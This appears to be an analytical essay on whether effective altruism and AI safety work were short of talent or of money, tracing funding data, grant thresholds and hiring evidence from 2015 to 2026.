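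Todd gave Teach For America, which recruits and trains large numbers of graduates to teach in American schools, as an example of what the movement lacked. The movement had no similar programme that could take in a thousand people and put them to work on its main problems.

Todd and Muehlhauser interpreted Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round differently. Muehlhauser had blamed his organisation's limited ability to assess people and put them to work. Todd argued that a foundation with billions of dollars would have hired more of the people on trial if they could have worked well straight away, though he acknowledged that he did not know its reasons. The hiring figures fit both views, because an organisation with little capacity for training will hire few people unless they need little of it.

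Todd defended a version of his original claim with what he called the outside institutions argument. He argued that even if EA organisations had no room, a motivated person could find a paid job in government, a university or another foundation and work on the same problems there. Koehler objected that 80,000 Hours chose problems partly because other institutions neglected them, so such jobs should be hard to find. Todd answered that these employers often give staff some freedom to choose their subject, and that nothing would happen there unless someone who cared took the job. His answer is convincing for academics who control their own research, but less so for junior officials whose work is assigned to them.

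He still held his 2015 view that AI safety researchers had to care about the problem. He thought money could increase their number only slowly, for example through Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship.

The movement's vocabulary changed soon afterwards. In June 2021, an editor renamed the EA Forum wiki entry *Constraints on effective altruism*, which came to list entrepreneurship, vetting, risk tolerance and coordination alongside talent and funding.

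### Which explanations contradict the original claim

| Explanation | What was scarce | What one would expect to see | Effect on the talent claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Time to train and manage | Employers reject people they consider good enough | Contradicts it for people who need training |
| Seniority | Experienced, independent staff | Open senior posts and crowded junior ones | Refines it: true of senior posts, false of junior ones |
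| Delegation | Ways to divide work among many people | Hundreds apply for one job while other useful work goes undone | Contradicts it for generalists |
| Networks | Personal connections | New projects hire competent acquaintances | Contradicts it where ordinary competence is enough |
| Vetting | Evaluators and expert advisers | Good projects wait a long time for decisions | Contradicts it for founders, supports it for grantmakers |
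| Weak projects (Melchin, Zabel) | Developed proposals and mentors | Few applications, or many that need extensive help | Refines it: founders and mentors are scarce |
| Unclear questions (Flynn) | Disentanglement researchers | Able people wait until the questions become clearer | Refines it: one rare skill holds back the rest |
| Specialist skills (Todd, 2020) | People above a high threshold | Those above it find work easily | Refines it |

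The explanations that contradict the claim do so only for particular groups of people, and none implies that the movement was mainly short of money. If an employer turned someone down because it had too few managers, that person would have helped it little by earning to give, unless it could use the money to hire managers. The same donation could have done more at an organisation such as Hurford's, which had candidates it could not afford to hire.

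People still disagreed about the practical consequences in February 2026, when Nick Laing asked in the discussion of *80,000 Hours says we need more people* whether the field needed more people if its organisations could not absorb them, or whether it needed more jobs first. The answer depends partly on how long the shortage of capacity lasts. 80,000 Hours noted in its 2018 clarification that employers tend to describe their needs over the next year or so, while someone investing in new skills should look 5 to 20 years ahead. A student who trains for a decade may then be able to supervise others, but someone who needs a junior post now depends on existing supervisors.

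## What happened when funding rose and fell after 2020

Funding for the movement's long-term causes, including AI safety, grew quickly in 2021 and early 2022, fell abruptly in November 2022, and was growing fast again by 2026. These swings are a rough test of the talent claim. If the limit was a shortage of suitable people, extra money should have achieved little and losing it should have done little harm. Grantmakers should instead have found good uses for the extra funds, and had to turn down good work when those funds disappeared, if the limit was money.

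### Todd's 2021 estimate

In July 2021, Todd returned to his 2015 argument in an update for 80,000 Hours. He estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the causes the movement supported, and that the movement had about 7,400 active members, 2,600 of them highly engaged. The figures covered all causes, not just AI safety. Todd called them extremely rough and said the money total could easily be wrong by $10 billion.

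He used "committed" to mean money he expected donors to give eventually. Nearly half of it, $22.5 billion, was 90% of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. Another $16.5 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, a two-year-old cryptocurrency exchange whose chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he would donate most of his wealth. Donors were actually giving about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of the total.

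Todd thought committed money had grown by 37% a year since 2015 and actual giving by 21%. Membership had grown by about 14% in 2020, though he thought there was a reasonable chance it had not grown at all. He concluded that the funding overhang was larger than in 2015, and used round numbers to show how. If F is the committed money, y the share of it that donors can spend each year indefinitely, N the number of members, s the share of members whom donors would employ and c the yearly cost of employing one, then

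overhang = yF − scN

For 2015, he assumed that donors had $10 billion and could spend 2% of it a year, and that 30% of the 2,500 members were on donors' payrolls at a cost of $100,000 each. Donors could therefore spend $200 million a year but needed only $75 million for salaries, leaving $125 million. With $50 billion and 7,500 members in 2021, and the other assumptions unchanged, the surplus was $775 million a year.

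The formula counts money that donors could spend as if they were going to spend it. In 2021 they were giving less than half of the $1 billion a year in Todd's example. Removing FTX's $16.5 billion from his actual estimates still leaves a surplus of about $370 million a year. So the formula predicts plenty of money after FTX's collapse, when AI safety grantmakers were turning down work they wanted to fund. An overhang across the whole movement does not help an applicant if donors prefer to spend the money later or on something else.

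Todd thought the overhang had made researchers with ideas for large projects, managers who could run them and grantmakers who could assess them more valuable. He would typically have chosen one such person over $3 million a year in donations, and often over $10 million. He was less encouraging about supporting roles, because he estimated that about 240 opened each year in 80,000 Hours' top problem areas, while perhaps 1,000 early-career members wanted one.

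Todd wrote in a footnote that donors had found it harder to spend money well on AI safety than on biosecurity. Spending on AI safety had taken longer because, unlike biosecurity, it had no existing field of conventional researchers to draw on.

Todd also warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value. He thought technology shares and cryptocurrencies were fairly likely to crash in the short term, but still expected the overhang to last at least five years.

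### The Future Fund and its collapse

FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund in late February 2022. By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth about $20 million. It dealt with the shortage of grantmakers by recruiting more than 100 outsiders and giving them budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. These outsiders, and a second group who could recommend grants but had no budgets, accounted for 60 of the 76 AI grants. The fund also received more than 1,700 applications in a three-week open call and accepted 69, or 4%.

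People therefore took up the new money within months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody was available to use it. It is less clear how much the money achieved. The Future Fund thought its open call had gone somewhat worse than expected, and it had planned a fuller review of the outsiders' grants for October, a month before FTX failed.

Grantmakers elsewhere still thought they had too few good applicants that summer. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, makes small grants to individuals and new projects, mainly to reduce risks from AI and biotechnology. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Term Future Fund*, reported that the fund accepted 54% of applications in late 2021, excluding those rejected without a full review. In the discussion of that report, Linchuan Zhang, a manager at the fund, wrote that a lack of great applications limited the fund far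 more than a lack of money did.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. According to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), the Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and said the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Open Philanthropy's main source of money, shares in Facebook's parent company Meta, had also fallen in value. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI safety, biosecurity and movement building while it decided how much more selective to be.

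In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy had ranked nearly all its long-term grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, and then chosen a cut-off that would keep its spending sustainable. By value, 40% of its own past grants clearly met the new standard, and another 30% met it under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would still have qualified. He said the others had not been bad grants. The standard had risen because other funders had less money and there were more people to fund, including in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

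Yet Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's spending on these causes to stay level or rise. He also said it would have to roughly double to be on course to use up the available capital within about 20 years. Applicants were short of money partly because Open Philanthropy, their main funder, was saving for later projects money that could have funded many of those it now rejected.

### Good applications without funding

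The Long-Term Future Fund published enough figures to compare the periods before and after the crash. Its managers score applications from −5 to +5 and fund those whose average score exceeds a threshold. The figures for applications and awards come from *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), and the thresholds come from the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023). The monthly awards in the table and the number of applications in its last row are averages calculated from the totals.

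| Period | Applications per month | Accepted, excluding desk rejections | Awards per month | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2021 | 35 | 54% | $0.35M | 2.0 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 69 in 2022, 90 in early 2023 | 50% | $0.81M | 2.0, then 2.5 from November 2022 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 75 | 24% | $0.57M | 2.5, then 2.9 by August 2023 |

Desk rejections are applications turned down without a full review, mostly because they have little to do with the fund's aims. The acceptance rate halved even with these excluded, so a rise in irrelevant applications cannot explain the fall. The higher threshold is better evidence of a shortage of money, because it means the fund was rejecting work it would previously have paid for. By the fund's own scores, the standard it adopted in November 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. In mid-2023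 it also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met the new standard.

At the end of August, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch, 2023) reported that the fund wanted $6.2 million for the next six months and expected $2.1 million. Zhang, who wrote it as Linch, had said the opposite a year earlier. Another manager, Lawrence Chan, had looked at a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund a third to a half of them, a much higher share than the fund could afford. Oliver Habryka, also a manager, said many of the blocked applications came from recent participants in MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. They wanted to continue the research they had begun there, and their applications were better than usual.

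These statements come from a fundraising appeal, so the managers had a reason to stress the shortage. But *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a post from July 2023, described the same reversal. Its author, relying mostly on word of mouth, wrote that for several years alignment grantmakers had money left over after funding everyone they found promising, but that within a month or two money had become the limit.

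Part of the fund's shortage came from a change in Open Philanthropy's support rather than from FTX. Open Philanthropy had supplied 40 to 45% of the fund's money in 2022. In 2023 the two organisations wanted more independence from each other, so Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a temporary offer to give $2 for every $1 from other donors. The worst of the gap closed quickly. By 13 September, donors had given or firmly promised $1.1 million, worth $3.3 million with matching. Linch then said the fund was no longer very short of money for the next six months, though it could still make good use of more.

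How much harm did the shortage do? To help donors judge, the Long-Term Future Fund blended real applications into fictional ones and listed what it would add at each level of funding:

- With $1 million over six months, it could pay a researcher with a machine learning PhD $120,000 for a year's work on a new way to interpret language models.
- With $5 million, it could add $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to study safety evaluations with a senior researcher.
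- With $7.5 million, it could add $85,000 for a computer science PhD who had already received one grant without producing substantial results.
- With $10 million, it could add $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think particularly important.

On this evidence, extra money became less useful gradually, and having $1 million instead of $5 million hurt the fund much more than having $7.5 million instead of $10 million would have. The fund added that before the crash it had never spent as much as $7.5 million in six months, which supports Zhang's 2022 comment that its grantmaking was then limited by the number of good applications.

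A year later, there were still plausible projects near the funding cut-off. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* (2024) lists nine lightly fictionalised projects that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months. They include a $60,000 project for a published machine learning researcher to study deception in language models, and a $65,000 project for three people to build a test of how strongly such models pursue goals. The list does not show which projects were funded.

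The Long-Term Future Fund was short of evaluators' time as well as money. Asya Bergal, its departing chair, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that it had grown from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023, but had not stayed fast and reliable. The median applicant waited 29 days, and the fund often failed to answer urgent requests in time.

### A larger field than in 2017

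The fund was awarding more money per month after the crash than before the boom, about $0.57 million compared with $0.35 million. Its managers still felt shorter of money, because they were receiving twice as many applications and thought the applications were better. At the acceptance rate and average grant size of 2022, 35 applications a month would have cost about $450,000, and 90 would have cost about $1.2 million. The growth in applicants could have caused a shortage even if FTX had survived.

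Some of that growth may have come from people who lost FTX's support in the crash and looked for another funder. But applications had already doubled in 2022, and the Future Fund was active for most of that year. The Future Fund probably also increased later demand for grants by encouraging people to leave other jobs for AI safety. If so, the fall in funding did not undo the effect of the rise, because those people stayed in the field after the money had gone.

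Public concern about AI and the number of training programmes both grew over the same period. The technology also changed. Many of the fund's listed projects are experiments on large language models, and a newcomer can now run such experiments on a modest stipend. Those models did not exist in 2017, when MIRI was looking for people who could do an unusual kind of mathematics.

A shortage of money in 2023 is therefore consistent with the claim that AI safety was short of people in 2017, since the field spent the years in between training people. But the crash is evidence against forecasts that the shortage of people would last. Todd had expected the overhang to continue until at least 2026, but two years after his update the Long-Term Future Fund was turning away applicants it considered good.

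### People looking for jobs after 2022

Most evidence about job seekers from this period concerns EA organisations in general. *Thank You For Your Time* reports a survey of 91 people, conducted in August and September 2023 through online groups for EA members and job seekers, and 19 short follow-up interviews. Nearly half the respondents were in the first ten years of their careers, and another 16.5% were recent graduates. Of the 84 who described how they felt about the search, 89% mentioned negative feelings such as stress, frustration or hopelessness.

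Nineteen respondents said they needed to change fields, and 13 mentioned competition as an obstacle. Interviewees complained that employers gave no useful feedback, advertised "entry-level" jobs that required long experience, and seemed to prefer graduates of elite Western universities. The researcher concluded that the main problem was that more people wanted these jobs than employers could hire, which better networking or feedback would not solve. But people who had already found work were unlikely to answer, and the study did not include employers. It therefore gives a good account of the job search but little evidence of whether the respondents could have done the jobs.

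Two years later, in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, Ball (2025) described applying for about 25 jobs since January. Each had drawn hundreds of applicants, and a vacancy at Open Philanthropy had drawn more than 1,200. Ball argued that the movement already had plenty of committed, capable people, at least for ordinary work such as communications and fundraising, which would make months of tests and interviews a poor use of employers' time and money.

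Bella, who recruited for 80,000 Hours, replied that five of her hiring rounds had each attracted between 91 and 137 applicants. She thought many of the 715 vacancies then on 80,000 Hours' job board got few or no applications from readers of the EA Forum. Her colleague Conor added that the problems the movement worked on were short of talent even if the movement itself was not. His version of the claim covers the whole world rather than just EA organisations, which makes it more plausible but much harder to test.

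Lauren, who worked for a careers service for animal advocates, offered better evidence. The service had advertised about 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024. Employers had to re-advertise 18% of the roughly 380 jobs it considered high-impact, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Repeat advertisements suggest that an employer did not find anyone it wanted, which a count of applicants cannot show. They do not show whether the employer's standards were sensible. Nobody in the discussion offered similar figures for AI safety.

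### The 2024 leaders' survey

Leaders still said they could use both money and people. In its 2024 survey, Rethink Priorities asked the 25 respondents to imagine a new donor who would support their organisation until an extra dollar did less than half as much good as it did now. The median answer for the next year was $5 million, and the answers totalled $86.25 million.

On average, the same leaders thought the movement would need about $2 million to make up for missing out on someone with the lifetime potential of a typical junior employee, and $7.3 million for a senior one. Rethink Priorities pointed out that, on these figures, a project with a 10% chance of recruiting one such junior person each year could justify a budget of $200,000 a year. A shortage of good people can therefore create a need for money to recruit them.

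The survey did not repeat the old ratings of talent and funding, so it cannot show which constraint was tighter. The meeting's organisers had also chosen guests partly for their work on fundraising and the movement's public image. Leaders had 30 minutes for the survey, and several said they might have answered differently with more time.

Leaders rated leadership and strategy the most valuable skill for the movement as a whole to recruit over the next five years, at 6.8 out of 7. Management, policy expertise and media experience also scored highly, while many technical skills scored lower. Leaders also agreed strongly that AI safety should include many more people who were not interested in effective altruism. In 2015, Todd had considered an effective altruist mindset crucial for nearly every scarce role, and dropping that requirement makes the pool of possible recruits much larger.

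### More money than grantmakers could handle

By 2025, spending on AI safety was many times its pre-2020 level. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) put it in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave about $40 million for technical AI safety research in 2024 and more than $140 million in 2025. Julian Hazell, one of its grantmakers, reported that the technical team had tripled over roughly the same period and that the average dollar seemed to do about as much good as before. The team was judging its own grants, but if Hazell is right, good projects had previously gone unfunded because there were too few people to assess them.

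Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, argued that the field was short of grantmakers rather than money. Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures' money that year. It estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If it hired one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving often hired fewer people than planned, and had extended the latest application deadline because too few people applied.

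Part of the reason was that Coefficient Giving changed how it made grants. It increasingly looked for gaps in the field and recruited founders to fill them, which took far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. Hazell explained in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that this work requires a view on which risks matter most, what the field lacks and who could provide it.

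One commenter, who had been a temporary grantmaker for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. That fund made grants after a month or two of investigation. The commenter could immediately name five organisations that could use an extra $10 million, including MATS and the AI testing groups METR and Apollo, and asked why Coefficient Giving needed more staff to make grants like these if they were good.

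Coefficient Giving replied that an organisation could do good work and still have a funding gap. The organisation might want money from other donors, its next project might fall below Coefficient Giving's standard, or it might be waiting for a review that nobody had time to do. Only the last reason is a shortage of grantmakers. If most gaps arose because the next project was not good enough, more grantmakers would help only by finding better projects.

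The discussion also returned to the 2018 complaint that organisations asked for people and then rejected nearly everyone who applied. Hazell had earlier said that plenty of bright young people applied, but few candidates had perhaps six or more years' experience and could manage others. Coefficient Giving partly disagreed in its post, saying that four recent recruits had joined during or soon after their studies, but that it could hire only so many beginners before it needed more managers. Another commenter noted that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford.

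Money was still scarce for some kinds of work. Todd estimated in early 2025 that Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. It had stopped supporting several categories of work, including that of some groups close to MIRI. As a private foundation, it cannot pay for political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. An advocacy group could therefore be short of money in 2026 even though Coefficient Giving had more than it had people to spend.

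### Pledges from Anthropic's founders

Far larger sums may follow. The seven founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated that each owned just over 1.8% of the company. The news publication Transformer calculated that the pledges were worth about $37.8 billion in total at the $380 billion valuation from Anthropic's February 2026 fundraising. By comparison, Todd's 2021 total for all donors and causes was $46 billion.

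These pledges do not count as grants. They are not legally binding, their value depends on the share price, and the founders have not promised all of the money to AI safety. In 2021, Todd counted $16.5 billion from FTX's founders on a similar basis, and it was gone 16 months later.

If the founders gave away 5% of the total each year and half of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $950 million a year at that valuation. At Coefficient Giving's rate of $30 million to $100 million per new grantmaker, the field would need about 10 to 30 more grantmakers to spend it. Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide were doing this work seriously.
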